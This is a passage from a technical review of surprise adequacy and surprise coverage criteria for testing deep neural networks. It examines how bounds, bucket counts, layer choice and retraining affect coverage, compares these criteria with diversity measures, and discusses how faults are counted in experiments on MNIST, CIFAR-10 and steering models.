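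The number of buckets can also reverse the order of two suites, even with fixed bounds. Suppose *U* = 4 and we compare suite A with a suite whose scores are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.55. With four buckets, suite A covers 25% and the other suite 75%. With 20 buckets, suite A covers 20% and the other suite 15%, because suite A's four images fall in separate buckets while the other suite's last two images share one. As buckets get narrower, the order depends less on how much of the range a suite's scores span and more on how few of them are nearly identical.

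Kim and colleagues used the bounds to choose images for retraining as well as to calculate coverage. They divided the range into quarters and drew images from the lowest quarter, the lower half, the lower three quarters or the whole range. Raising *U* could put an image that had counted as highly surprising into the lowest quarter.

### Defaults in the released software

The code that Kim, Feldt and Yoo released with the 2018 article lets users set the upper bound, *U*, and the number of buckets, *n*. According to its README, the defaults are 2,000 for *U* and 1,000 for *n*, and coverage "may vary depending on the upper bound". The README lists no option for a lower bound, which fits the 2018 formula, where the range starts at zero.

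The researchers used the default upper bound of 2,000 for LSA on MNIST. It is unsuitable for DSA, whose scores are around 1. With 1,000 buckets, each bucket is 2 wide, so every DSA score above 0 and up to 2 belongs to the first one. The MNIST test images that marked 460 buckets in the published experiment would all fall into that one bucket, giving a coverage of 0.1%. The README's example command for DSA does not set an upper bound, so a user who copies it and relies on the documented defaults should expect a similar figure. A figure that low is easy to notice, but a smaller mismatch, such as a bound of 100 used for another model's LSA scores, could produce a plausible percentage that nobody would question.

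Some studies also use 1,000 buckets because earlier studies did. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, for example, took the number from the study it set out to replicate. Using the same number of buckets does not make results comparable, because the width of a bucket also depends on the bounds. In Kim and colleagues' 2023 LSA settings, bucket width ranged from 0.07 for Chauffeur to about 3.2 for CIFAR-100.

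A later tool, documented in dnn-tip's *Surprise Adequacy*, takes the number of buckets and an upper limit, and can use one extra bucket for everything above the limit. In the eight-image example, the image with a score of 2.45 would fall into this overflow bucket. A suite then gets some credit for including an input above the limit, but a second such input adds nothing, even if its score is much higher. The overflow bucket makes the result less dependent on the exact position of *U*, but it also gives credit for the irrelevant images that the bound was meant to exclude.

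The bounds can also determine whether a numerical failure counts towards coverage. The density estimate behind LSA is unstable when the traces contain many neurons, and dnn-tip returns a score of 0 if the calculation fails despite its safeguards. Under the 2018 definition, a score of exactly 0 doesn't count towards coverage. With a range from −180 to 2,000, the same 0 would cover a bucket near the low-surprise end, even though it isn't a real measurement. Such failures are very rare according to the replication study, but a tester should check for them before counting buckets.

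### The choice of layer

Every surprise score depends on the layer used to compute it. A common assumption is that the deepest hidden layer is best because it represents an input's most abstract features. Kim and colleagues tested this by computing scores from individual layers and measuring how well each layer's scores separated adversarial examples from ordinary test images.

The 2018 results for LSA on CIFAR-10 show that no single layer is best. The table compares the network's first pooling layer with its deepest hidden layer. The FGSM attack alters an image in one step, while the BIM-B attack uses many small steps.

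| Layer | AUC for FGSM | AUC for BIM-B |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Deepest hidden layer | 0.59 | 0.996 |

A tester who chose the layer with FGSM in mind would do noticeably worse on BIM-B, while choosing it for BIM-B would reduce detection of FGSM almost to guessing. For DSA on the same model, the deepest layer was best for three of the five attacks. Computing DSA from every neuron in the network did not solve the problem, as it gave an AUC of 0.72 for BIM-B, compared with 0.90 from the deepest layer alone.

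In 2023, Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison for four classifiers and all three scores. The deepest layer gave the best detection in 17 of 57 combinations of model, score and attack (30%), which is more often than a randomly chosen layer would. Weiss and colleagues list sensitivity to the layer among the known weaknesses of surprise adequacy, citing an example from the 2018 results in which changing the layer lowers the AUC from 0.99 to 0.82.

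These experiments show that the choice of layer can strongly affect which inputs are surprising, and a suite's coverage depends on how surprising its inputs are. For instance, a set of road scenes with different lighting could have widely spread scores in an early layer that responds to brightness and tightly clustered scores in a later layer that responds to the shape of the road. The experiments measured detection, however, so they do not directly show how much coverage varies between layers.

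In 2018, Kim and colleagues computed LSA on CIFAR-10 from the sixth activation layer to study accuracy, from the third to measure coverage and from the fifth to choose images for retraining. They may have had good practical reasons, but evidence about the scores from one layer does not automatically support the coverage computed from another.

For LSA, a tester also has to decide which neurons to drop. The default filter removes neurons whose variance on the training data is below 0.00001. In 2023, Kim and colleagues tried stricter thresholds and no filter. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, a threshold of 0.001 gave the best detection most often, and it left 70 of the 128 neurons in the MNIST layer. For one attack on MNIST, the AUC of LSA was 0.69 with all 128 neurons and 0.34 with the default filter, which removed only eight. The detector was a small classifier trained on 1% of the images,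 and it may have learned the relationship backwards in the second case, since reversing an AUC of 0.34 gives 0.66, close to the unfiltered result.

### Training the same network again

Training a network twice on the same data usually produces two different sets of weights, because the weights start at random values and training often includes other random steps. The two networks may be equally accurate and still produce different activation traces for the same image.

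Across the 100 MNIST networks that Weiss and colleagues trained, the AUC for detecting altered images varied as follows:

| Altered images | Score | Standard deviation of AUC | Highest minus lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | DSA | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| Adversarial | LSA | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Corrupted | DSA | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Corrupted | LSA | 0.008 | 0.037 |

(The article prints a minimum of 0.046 for DSA on adversarial examples. With a maximum of 0.988 and a range of 0.023, the true minimum must have been about 0.965.)

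LSA varied more than DSA in both tests. The width of the bumps in the density estimate strongly affected this variation, but two standard rules for setting the width, including the one Kim and colleagues used, kept the variation low. Weiss and colleagues warned that their evidence comes from a single small, clean dataset and that the results might differ on other data.

Coverage could be less stable than these figures suggest, because a change in the scores that preserves their order leaves AUC the same but can still move inputs into different buckets. Weiss and colleagues did not measure coverage, so their experiment does not show how large this effect is in practice.

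The definition of LSA does show that such shifts are possible. Suppose that every neuron in a layer with *d* neurons starts producing outputs *c* times as large, for training images and new images alike. If the bumps widen in proportion, as they do under the rule that Kim and colleagues used, the traces occupy a volume $c^d$ times as large and the density falls by that factor. Every score therefore changes by the same amount:

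$$\mathrm{LSA}_{\text{new}}(x) = \mathrm{LSA}_{\text{old}}(x) + d\,\log c$$

Filtering leaves 120 neurons in the MNIST model, so doubling their outputs adds about 83 to every LSA score. Under the 2023 settings for that model, each score would move by about 38 buckets. The shift would also exceed the width of Chauffeur's range, which was 70.

A doubling like this need not affect the model's behaviour. Many networks use units that output zero when their summed input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. In such a network, doubling the weights and offsets feeding into a layer and halving the weights leading out of it doubles the layer's outputs but leaves the next layer's summed inputs unchanged, so every prediction stays the same. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have different LSC for the same suite and bounds. DSA and MDSA do not have this problem, because the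 factor *c* cancels in both formulas. This is a reason to prefer them for comparing coverage between versions of a model, although retraining changes the traces in more complicated ways than scaling.

Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several independently trained networks and averaging the results. This suits research on the score itself, where one lucky training run could mislead. It is less helpful to a team about to release one particular model, because an average over 100 networks trained the same way describes the training procedure rather than how the team's test suite exercises that model.

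### Possible rules for the bounds and buckets

Testers can take the upper bound, *U*, from the suite's own scores instead of setting it by hand. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella chose it from the scores observed on the test data so that every input fell into one of the 1,000 buckets. They assumed that testers would do the same in practice.

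The rule works for its intended purpose, ordering the inputs of a fixed test set, but it works less well for grading suites. If each suite supplies its own bound, the percentages for two suites refer to different buckets, and one extreme image can lower a suite's coverage, as in the earlier example. An irrelevant image would also extend the range, which the bound was originally meant to prevent. Taking one bound from all the suites under comparison puts them on the same scale, but the tester might have to recalculate the old results whenever a suite is added.

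Bounds taken from the training data would stay fixed as suites grow. The criteria of Ma and colleagues already take each neuron's range from its training outputs. To do the same for surprise scores, the tester would have to leave each training image out of the comparison when scoring it. Otherwise, its DSA would be 0, and its own contribution would inflate the density used for LSA. Even with this precaution, the bounds may be too tight, since a network often fits its training images more closely than new ones, and ordinary test images could fall outside.

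Using scores from a validation set, made up of images from the same source as the training data but not used in training, would avoid this bias. A team could set *U* at the score that 99% of validation images stay below. But this would exclude the top 1% of ordinary images and almost everything more surprising, which are among the inputs most likely to reveal mispredictions. A higher bound would include them, but the team would have to decide how much higher to set it.

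Developers could base that decision on examples. For a steering model, they could collect images of rain, glare and dirty lenses that they consider realistic, score them and set *U* just above the highest score. This would tie the bound to Kim and colleagues' argument about relevance. Engineers would still have to use judgement, but they can discuss whether a picture is realistic more easily than whether a DSA of 2.5 is too high.

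Another remedy is to use quantile buckets, whose boundaries are placed so that each bucket contains an equal share of the validation scores. Coverage then depends only on how inputs rank among the validation images, so a constant shift in LSA does not matter as long as the tester recomputes the boundaries for each model. Independent inputs from the same source as a large validation set are equally likely to land in any bucket, so the tester can also calculate their expected coverage in advance. With 100 buckets, 500 such images should cover about 99%. A suite of 500 images that covers only 60% is clearly less varied in its scores than a random sample would be. The tester cannot calculate this baseline for equal-width buckets, because it depends on the unknown shape of the score distribution.

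Quantile buckets lose detail among highly surprising inputs. Suppose boundaries at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 divide the validation scores into five equal groups, with everything above 0.5 in the last bucket. The eight-image suite then covers three of the five buckets, or 60%, and its five most surprising images all fall in the last one, so an image with a score of 0.52 counts the same as one with 2.45. Quantile buckets are therefore good for checking whether a suite resembles ordinary data but poor for measuring how far it goes beyond that data. Adding several equal-width buckets above the highest validation score would restore some of this detail, but would again require choosing an upper bound.

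Finally, testers can report coverage for several settings. Once they have the scores, they can try dozens of values of *U* and *n* in little extra time. In the replication study, ordering the MNIST images by surprise coverage took less than a second longer than ordering them by the raw scores, whereas computing the DSA scores took more than 17 minutes. Changing the layer takes longer because it requires new traces and new scores.

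If one suite has higher coverage than another at every reasonable setting, the choice of bounds does not affect the comparison. If the order reverses, as it does for suites A and B between *U* = 1 and *U* = 3, the report should show where. It should also give the number of inputs below *L* and above *U*, so that readers can tell whether those inputs explain a low percentage. Teams would do well to fix the settings before they see the results, because choosing *U* afterwards could let them make either suite look better.

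## Whether higher coverage means more diverse inputs

Kim and colleagues describe a test suite with high surprise coverage as diverse, with inputs ranging from very similar to the training data to very different from it. The idea that diversity is valuable comes from ordinary software testing, where similar inputs tend to run the same code and reveal the same faults. The researchers regard surprise coverage, neuron coverage and the refinements of neuron coverage as attempts to measure how diverse a set of inputs is.

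Kim and colleagues argue that diversity is more meaningful when testers measure it relative to the training data, because a model is more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. A neatly written 1 and a neatly written 8 look very different, but a digit classifier has been trained on thousands of each, so neither is likely to expose a weakness. A smudged 8 may be a better test, even if it looks much more like the neat 8 than the 1 does. Kim and colleagues therefore want a test suite to be "systematically diversified", with inputs at every level of surprise.

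This argument supports using the training data as the reference more than it supports spreading inputs evenly. If mispredictions become more common as surprise rises, testers have a reason to collect surprising inputs, but no obvious reason to value filling a bucket at the familiar end as highly as filling one at the surprising end. Kim and colleagues argue against simply collecting the strangest inputs, citing earlier work in which more distant test inputs were more likely to cause exceptions but might be less relevant.

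### Adding new kinds of input step by step

To check whether surprise coverage measured diversity or something else, Kim and colleagues enlarged test suites in steps and compared it with the neuron-based criteria at each step. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started with the 10,000 ordinary test images and added 1,000 adversarial examples per step, each time from a different attack. Besides FGSM and BIM-B, they used BIM-A, which normally stops as soon as the model errs, JSMA, which alters a few influential pixels, and C&W, which searches for a very small change that still causes an error.

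The table shows the 2018 results in per cent. Each column adds 1,000 images to all the earlier ones.

| Model | Criterion | Test set | + FGSM | + BIM-A | + BIM-B | + JSMA | + C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LSC | 29.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 56.3 | 61.9 | 62.0 |
| MNIST | DSC | 46.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| MNIST | Neuron coverage | 42.7 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 45.5 |
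| MNIST | k-multisection | 68.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| MNIST | Neuron boundary | 6.5 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| MNIST | Strong activation | 10.9 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSC | 46.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 61.1 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DSC | 66.2 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron coverage | 26.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.0 |
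| CIFAR-10 | k-multisection | 28.8 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neuron boundary | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Strong activation | 12.6 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 47.1 | 47.2 | 47.7 |

LSC and DSC rose at every step, though by widely varying amounts, while neuron coverage hardly moved. On MNIST, adding the BIM-B images raised LSC from 37.1% to 56.3%, or 192 new buckets, whereas the last 1,000 images, from C&W, added one bucket to LSC and 14 to DSC. Kim and colleagues computed this LSC from the deepest hidden layer, where the C&W images tend to score lower than ordinary ones, so most of them probably fell into LSC buckets that were already covered.

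The researchers added synthetic road scenes for the steering models. For Dave-2, they added 700 scenes with one black rectangle over the image, then 700 with several rectangles, then 700 with altered lighting. Its LSC rose by 12 points after the first addition, did not rise after the second, and rose by 34 points after the third. For Chauffeur, they added three sets of 1,000 images with random combinations of changes such as rotation, contrast and blur, and its LSC rose from 48.9% to 58.4%.

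Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023, without JSMA images for CIFAR-100.

| Model | Criterion | Test set | + FGSM | + BIM-A | + BIM-B | + JSMA | + C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LSC | 34.1 | 37.5 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| MNIST | DSC | 46.0 | 61.8 | 67.4 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| MNIST | MDSC | 53.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 | 73.1 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| SVHN | LSC | 43.3 | 48.6 | 49.6 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
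| SVHN | DSC | 48.1 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 63.7 |
| SVHN | MDSC | 44.0 | 47.5 | 48.8 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSC | 34.3 | 38.8 | 39.8 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DSC | 64.8 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | MDSC | 31.1 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSC | 15.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 17.7 | – | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | DSC | 62.6 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 65.1 | – | 67.8 |
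| CIFAR-100 | MDSC | 16.4 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 18.2 | – | 23.0 |

Across these classifiers and the two steering models, surprise coverage rose by at least 0.1 points in 68 of 69 steps, compared with 79 of 100 for the neuron-based criteria. The exception was MDSC on CIFAR-10, which did not change when the C&W images were added. Kim and colleagues concluded that surprise coverage is more sensitive to added inputs than the neuron-based criteria are.

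Adding 1,000 BIM-B images on CIFAR-10 raised LSC by 1.9 points in the 2018 study and 39.1 points in the 2023 study. Between the studies, the researchers changed the bounds and moved from the third activation layer to the sixth. In their 2018 detection tests, LSA separated BIM-B images from ordinary ones almost perfectly in the sixth layer (an AUC of 0.997) but only moderately in the third (0.77). The same kind of addition can therefore appear to increase diversity very little or a great deal, depending on the settings.

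### Correlations between rising totals

In their 2018 article, the researchers concluded that surprise coverage correlates with the other criteria except neuron coverage, but they gave no coefficients. After a reviewer's question, they published some rank correlations on a web page, *SADL Experiment Result*. These range from 0.93 to 1.00, even for neuron coverage. According to the page, each one comes from only four to six points, and some are not statistically significant.

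A more serious problem is that each suite in the experiment contains the one before it, and none of these criteria can fall as a suite grows. Two series that both rise at every step have a rank correlation of exactly 1, whatever they measure. The number of images in the suite would therefore also have a perfect rank correlation with LSC on MNIST.

The coefficients on the page fall below 1 only because a criterion did not change at some steps. For example, neuron coverage on MNIST had one value for the first two suites and another for the next three, and these ties alone lower its coefficient to 0.926. LSC and DSC have identical coefficients for the same reason, although their largest increases came at different steps.

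The p-values don't help either, because they assume that every order of the values is equally likely, and here the values can only go up. Even under that assumption, the page's p-value of 0.000 for Chauffeur's perfect correlations is too low. Four points line up perfectly, in the same or the opposite direction, in 2 of 24 possible orders, so an exact test gives 0.083.

The running totals all rise as attacks are added, so comparing the gains at each step is fairer. On MNIST in 2018, the gains in LSC and DSC have a rank correlation of 0.1, and on CIFAR-10 it is 0.4. For LSC and k-multisection coverage, the correlation is 0.9 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Five gains per model are too few to establish a relationship or rule one out, and they depend on the order in which the attacks were added. Still, the criteria seem to agree much less consistently without the shared upward trend.

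Each step also changed both the size of the suite and the kind of input in it. Kim and colleagues did not add 1,000 more ordinary images for comparison, but we can roughly estimate the effect. The chance that another ordinary image reaches a new bucket is about equal to the share of existing images that are alone in their bucket. The 10,000 MNIST test images fell into 295 LSC buckets, so at most 295 of them were alone in one. Another 1,000 ordinary images would therefore be expected to add at most about 30 buckets, or 3 points. FGSM added 5.4 points and BIM-B 19.2, so suite size alone is unlikely to explain those gains.

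The experiment therefore gives some evidence that surprise coverage responds to unfamiliar kinds of input, but weaker evidence that it responds to diversity. The attacks altered existing test images slightly, so to a person each step mostly added near-copies of pictures like those already in the suite, even though the network reacted to them differently. Agreement with the neuron-based criteria is also a questionable check, because Kim and colleagues had already criticised those criteria as too coarse.

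### Equal distances in different directions

A surprise score records how far a trace lies from the training data but not in which direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the training traces of one class form a round cloud centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. MDSA is then simply the distance from the centre. A tester divides the range from 0 to 10 into ten buckets and compares two suites of four images, all classified as members of this class:

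| Suite | Image | Trace | MDSA | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Blurred | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed | Rotated | (0, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed | Overexposed | (−5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed | Partly covered | (0, −5) | 5 | 5 |
| Blur only | Blurred slightly | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Blur only | Blurred more | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Blur only | Blurred heavily | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Blur only | Blurred very heavily | (7, 0) | 7 | 7 |

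The mixed suite has 10% coverage and the blur suite 40%, although the mixed suite tests four kinds of damage and the blur suite only one. The average distance between two images' traces is also larger in the mixed suite, at 8.0 compared with 3.3 in the blur suite. A tester could raise the blur suite's coverage further by blurring the same photograph in smaller steps, until the suite reached every bucket up to that of the most heavily blurred version.

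With more neurons, even more varied inputs can share a bucket. In a layer of 64 neurons, 128 traces can lie 5 units from the centre, two along each neuron's axis in opposite directions. Any two traces would be at least 7 units apart, but all 128 inputs would fall in the same bucket.

High MDSC guarantees some spread among a suite's traces. Within a single class, two traces whose MDSA differs by 6 must be at least 6 apart, using the same distance measure as MDSA. The blur suite's scores run from 1 to 7, so its traces cannot all be nearly identical. Low MDSC does not guarantee little spread, as the mixed suite shows. LSA and DSA give a weaker guarantee than MDSA. If two inputs get different scores from the same formula and training data, their traces or predicted classes must differ, but we cannot tell by how much.

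### Measuring the spread among test inputs

A tester can instead measure how much the inputs differ from one another. In the example, the two neurons' variances add up to 25 for the mixed suite and 5 for the blur suite. NLC, the layer-wise criterion without buckets, builds on such variances. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021), which introduced NLC, argues that testers should judge a suite by the distributions of layer outputs it produces.

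Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, measured spread without using the model under test at all. Their preferred measure, geometric diversity, takes three steps:

1. Pass each image through VGG-16, a separate network already trained on ImageNet, and record the activations after its last convolutional layer as the image's features.
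2. Rescale each feature so that its lowest value in the suite is 0 and its highest is 1.
3. Put the feature vectors into a matrix *V*, with one row per image, and compute a determinant:

$$G(S) = \det\left(V V^{\top}\right)$$

For two images, *G* is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by their feature vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give an area of 1, so *G* is 1. If the second vector is instead (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, the area is 0.6 and *G* is 0.36. Two identical vectors enclose no area, so *G* is 0. For larger suites, *G* is a squared volume in more dimensions.

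The determinant can become too large for a computer to store, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use its logarithm. They also have to remove duplicates, because a single duplicate pair makes the determinant zero. It is also zero when there are more images than features, so a large suite needs a layer with at least as many features as images.

Like NLC, geometric diversity has no maximum and can fall when a suite grows. If the features' scale is held fixed, adding an image multiplies *G* by the squared distance from its vector to the span of the other vectors, and this factor can be below 1. The measure is therefore best suited to comparing suites of equal size.

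To check that geometric diversity captured real differences between images, the researchers took 20 sets of 100 images from a single class. They then replaced some of the images with ones from a second class, a third and so on up to ten, keeping the classes equally represented. Geometric diversity rose steadily with the number of classes. A measure based on standard deviations was less consistent, and another based on how well the set compresses did not rise at all. The test did not measure how well geometric diversity captures variety within a class, such as different handwriting styles for a 4.

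The standard deviation also has a weakness, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe. Two tight groups of inputs far apart can have a higher standard deviation than a set in which every input is different. For example, on a single feature, the values 0, 0, 10 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5, while 0, 3, 7 and 10 have one of about 3.8.

The comparison with surprise coverage avoided the main flaw of the cumulative experiment. Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew random suites of a fixed size from ordinary images, so neither measure could rise merely because a suite had grown. They used six combinations of model and dataset and five suite sizes from 100 to 1,000, which gives 30 correlations for each criterion:

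| | LSC | DSC |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with geometric diversity | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Significant positive correlations | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Significant negative correlations | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The one positive result was a correlation of 0.46 for suites of 400 CIFAR-10 images. With suites of 1,000 images, the correlation for the same model was −0.26. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two significant results in 30 are about what chance would produce.

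These results make a strong general relationship unlikely, but a weak one is still possible. The p-values in this comparison fit samples of about 18 to 50 suites per setting, although the study describes 60. With 18 suites, a correlation must exceed about 0.47 to be significant. Random suites from the same test set also tend to be similar in diversity, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Still, these suites varied enough for geometric diversity to correlate with the number of faults found in all 30 settings. Kim and colleagues' suites varied much more, but they also grew in size as they changed.

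The surprise coverage settings may also have weakened the relationship. Aghababaeyan and colleagues took them from earlier studies but applied them to several different models, so the bounds may have fitted poorly. If they used 1,000 buckets, as those studies did, differences in LSC between the smallest suites would partly reflect how many images happened to fall in the same narrow bucket. None of the studies described here varies diversity widely while holding suite size constant and checking several bounds.

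### Combinations of features

Input distribution coverage, introduced by Dola and colleagues, measures the percentage of targets covered and accounts for how the inputs differ. *TEASMA* (2023), which presents a method for assessing test suites, describes how testers first train a variational autoencoder on the model's training data. The autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from them. Ideally, each number represents one feature, such as the slant or thickness of a digit. Testers then divide this compressed space into parts and measure how thoroughly the test suite covers them.

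Covering every combination of features would be impractical, because ten features with five intervals each have almost 9.8 million combinations. Dola and colleagues therefore use combinatorial interaction testing, which requires a suite to cover only the combinations of a few features at a time. For two features at a time, there are 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 targets. One image covers 45 of these, one for each pair, but only one surprise bucket.

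This approach can distinguish the directions that a surprise score merges. Suppose the two coordinates in the earlier example were features of this kind, each divided into five equal intervals between −10 and 10. The mixed suite would cover four of the 25 combinations and the blur suite three, even though the blur suite has higher surprise coverage.

However, input distribution coverage might ignore most of those images in practice. It counts only inputs that follow the distribution of the training data, because the autoencoder's compressed representation is not reliable for others. *TEASMA* considers this restriction an advantage, since irrelevant images cannot raise the result. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), criticized the test generators it reviewed for not checking whether their inputs followed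 the training distribution. But the restriction also excludes many of the unusual inputs that surprise coverage was designed to reward.

Test inputs can be both diverse and rare. Guo and colleagues list a later method, CIT4DNN, that generates such inputs by applying combinatorial testing in a compressed space.

### Distance from the training data as a separate target

Kim and colleagues defined diversity relative to the training data, so supporters of surprise coverage can reply that it was never meant to measure how far test inputs lie from each other. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately excluded measures that compare one set with another. Because the two measures measure different things, a weak correlation between them does not show that either has failed.

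The reply is convincing but limited. A suite of 1,000 neat digits from all ten classes could have high geometric diversity yet contain nothing unlike the training data. With suitable bounds, a tester could detect this from the suite's low surprise coverage, but not from its geometric diversity, which is calculated without the training data.

But the reply also weakens the case Kim and colleagues made from their own experiment. If surprise coverage is meant to measure something different from other measures of diversity, its agreement with neuron-based criteria is not a good test of whether it does so. The reply also doesn't justify treating high coverage as a sign that a test suite contains many kinds of input. A tester who assumed this might stop after the blur series and never try a rotated image.

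Testers who want both kinds of diversity can measure them separately by sorting the inputs into surprise buckets and then comparing the traces or image features within each bucket. In the two-neuron example, this would show that the mixed suite has four very different images in one bucket, while the blur suite has one image in each of four buckets. Testers could then add milder and stronger versions of the rotated, overexposed and partly covered images to fill more buckets without relying on a single kind of damage.

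## Whether higher coverage means more faults found

Testers value coverage mainly because they hope it predicts how many of a model's faults a test suite will expose. For surprise coverage, this hope is based on the finding that models err more often on inputs with high surprise scores. But a hundred very surprising images that fall into only a few buckets could include more mispredictions than a hundred images spread evenly over the range of scores, which would have higher coverage. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether coverage predicts faults. The published results differ widely, partly because researchers have counted different things as faults.

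### What counts as a fault

In a program, a fault is a mistake in the code, such as a wrong comparison in an "if". One fault can make thousands of runs fail, and correcting the line stops all of those failures. A trained network has no such line to correct, so researchers have measured five other outcomes:

- *Mispredictions:* the number or share of inputs in the suite that the model gets wrong.
- *Clusters of mispredictions:* the number of groups of similar mispredictions that the suite touches, where each group stands for one underlying fault.
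- *Share of adversarial inputs:* how much of the suite consists of inputs altered to fool the model, whether or not the model falls for them.
- *Mutants killed:* the share of deliberately altered copies of the model (mutants) that the suite tells apart from the original.
- *Robustness:* how much an input can change before the model's output changes. This describes the model, not the suite.

Counting clusters of related mispredictions comes closest to what a tester wants. Suppose one suite produces 20 mispredictions, all of them blurred 7s, and another produces eight, caused by blur, glare, thick strokes and unusual slants. The second suite gives the developers four problems to work on instead of one. The plain count still matters, because a problem that affects one image in 20 is more urgent than one that affects one in 10,000, yet both add one to a count of clusters. The share of adversarial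 inputs and the number of mutants killed are stand-ins for faults, useful only if they rise and fall with real ones.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues developed a way to form such clusters. They ran each model on its training and test images and collected the images it misclassified. They used the VGG-16 network to turn each image into 512 features, then added the correct and predicted classes. They compressed these 514 numbers into fewer dimensions, grouped the images with an algorithm that finds densely packed points, and discarded those that belonged to no group. For a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, about 2,900 mispredictions formed 187 clusters.

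To check whether a cluster corresponds to a fault, they retrained the model on its original data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, then tested it on the other 15%. If the model had misclassified the images for the same reason, the retrained model should get most of the held-out ones right. Over the ten largest clusters, the 12-layer network classified 67% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 28% of the images in other clusters. For a second network, ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 30%.

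The gap supports the idea that the clusters capture different causes. The separation is imperfect, though, because retraining on one cluster also corrected more than a quarter of the images in the others. Some of that improvement may come from retraining itself, since a model trained again on the same data will make somewhat different mistakes. The check covered only the largest clusters, and smaller ones may be less reliable signs of a single fault.

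### Suite size and adversarial inputs

A fair comparison uses test suites of equal size. If size varies, coverage and the number of faults found can both rise with it, even when they are otherwise unrelated. The researcher draws many suites of the same size from one pool of inputs, measures the coverage and the faults found for each, and calculates the correlation.

Suppose a model errs on one image in ten regardless of the image's surprise score, and scores are equally likely to fall in any of ten buckets. Surprise is then useless for finding mispredictions, but larger suites still have more of both:

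| Suite size | Expected coverage | Expected mispredictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 2 |
| 50 | 99% | 5 |

Anyone who pooled suites of all three sizes would find a strong correlation. Among suites of 20 images, there would be none.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, showed how easily the size of a test set can mislead. They measured the k-multisection neuron coverage of 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images on a ResNet-20 network and got 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, but adding the other 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it slightly more, to 64.5%. The first increase by itself is therefore not evidence that the criterion responds to adversarial examples.

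Researchers had already found the same problem with code coverage in ordinary software testing. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and the faults a test suite detects after controlling for suite size. If surprise coverage also correlates only weakly with faults found, it would not be much worse than the criteria that inspired it.

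Even when suites are the same size, a second problem arises if they contain different shares of adversarial inputs. Suppose each suite has 20 images and there are 20 buckets. The model classifies all ordinary images correctly and all adversarial images incorrectly. The ordinary images' scores are equally likely to fall in any of the lowest four buckets. One attack spreads its images evenly over the other 16 buckets, while another puts all of its images in just one of those 16.

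| Adversarial images | Mispredictions | Expected coverage, spread-out attack | Expected coverage, clustered attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 42% | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| 15 | 15 | 65% | 20% |

Coverage rises with the number of mispredictions for the first attack and falls for the second, although both attacks cause a misprediction every time. The sign of the correlation depends on how widely the attacked images' scores spread compared with those of the ordinary images they replace. Even the positive correlation shows only that coverage responds to the first attack. It does not show whether coverage would help testers find mispredictions among the ordinary images the model will process in use.

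### Mispredictions in suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues controlled for test suite size in an experiment with nine pairs of model and dataset. Six pairs used image classifiers, two used the steering models Dave (called Dave-2 in Kim and colleagues' articles) and Chauffeur, and one used DeepSpeech, which recognises spoken words. For each model and kind of attack, they drew 500 suites at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs), mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They also drew 500 suites of each size from ordinary inputs alone.

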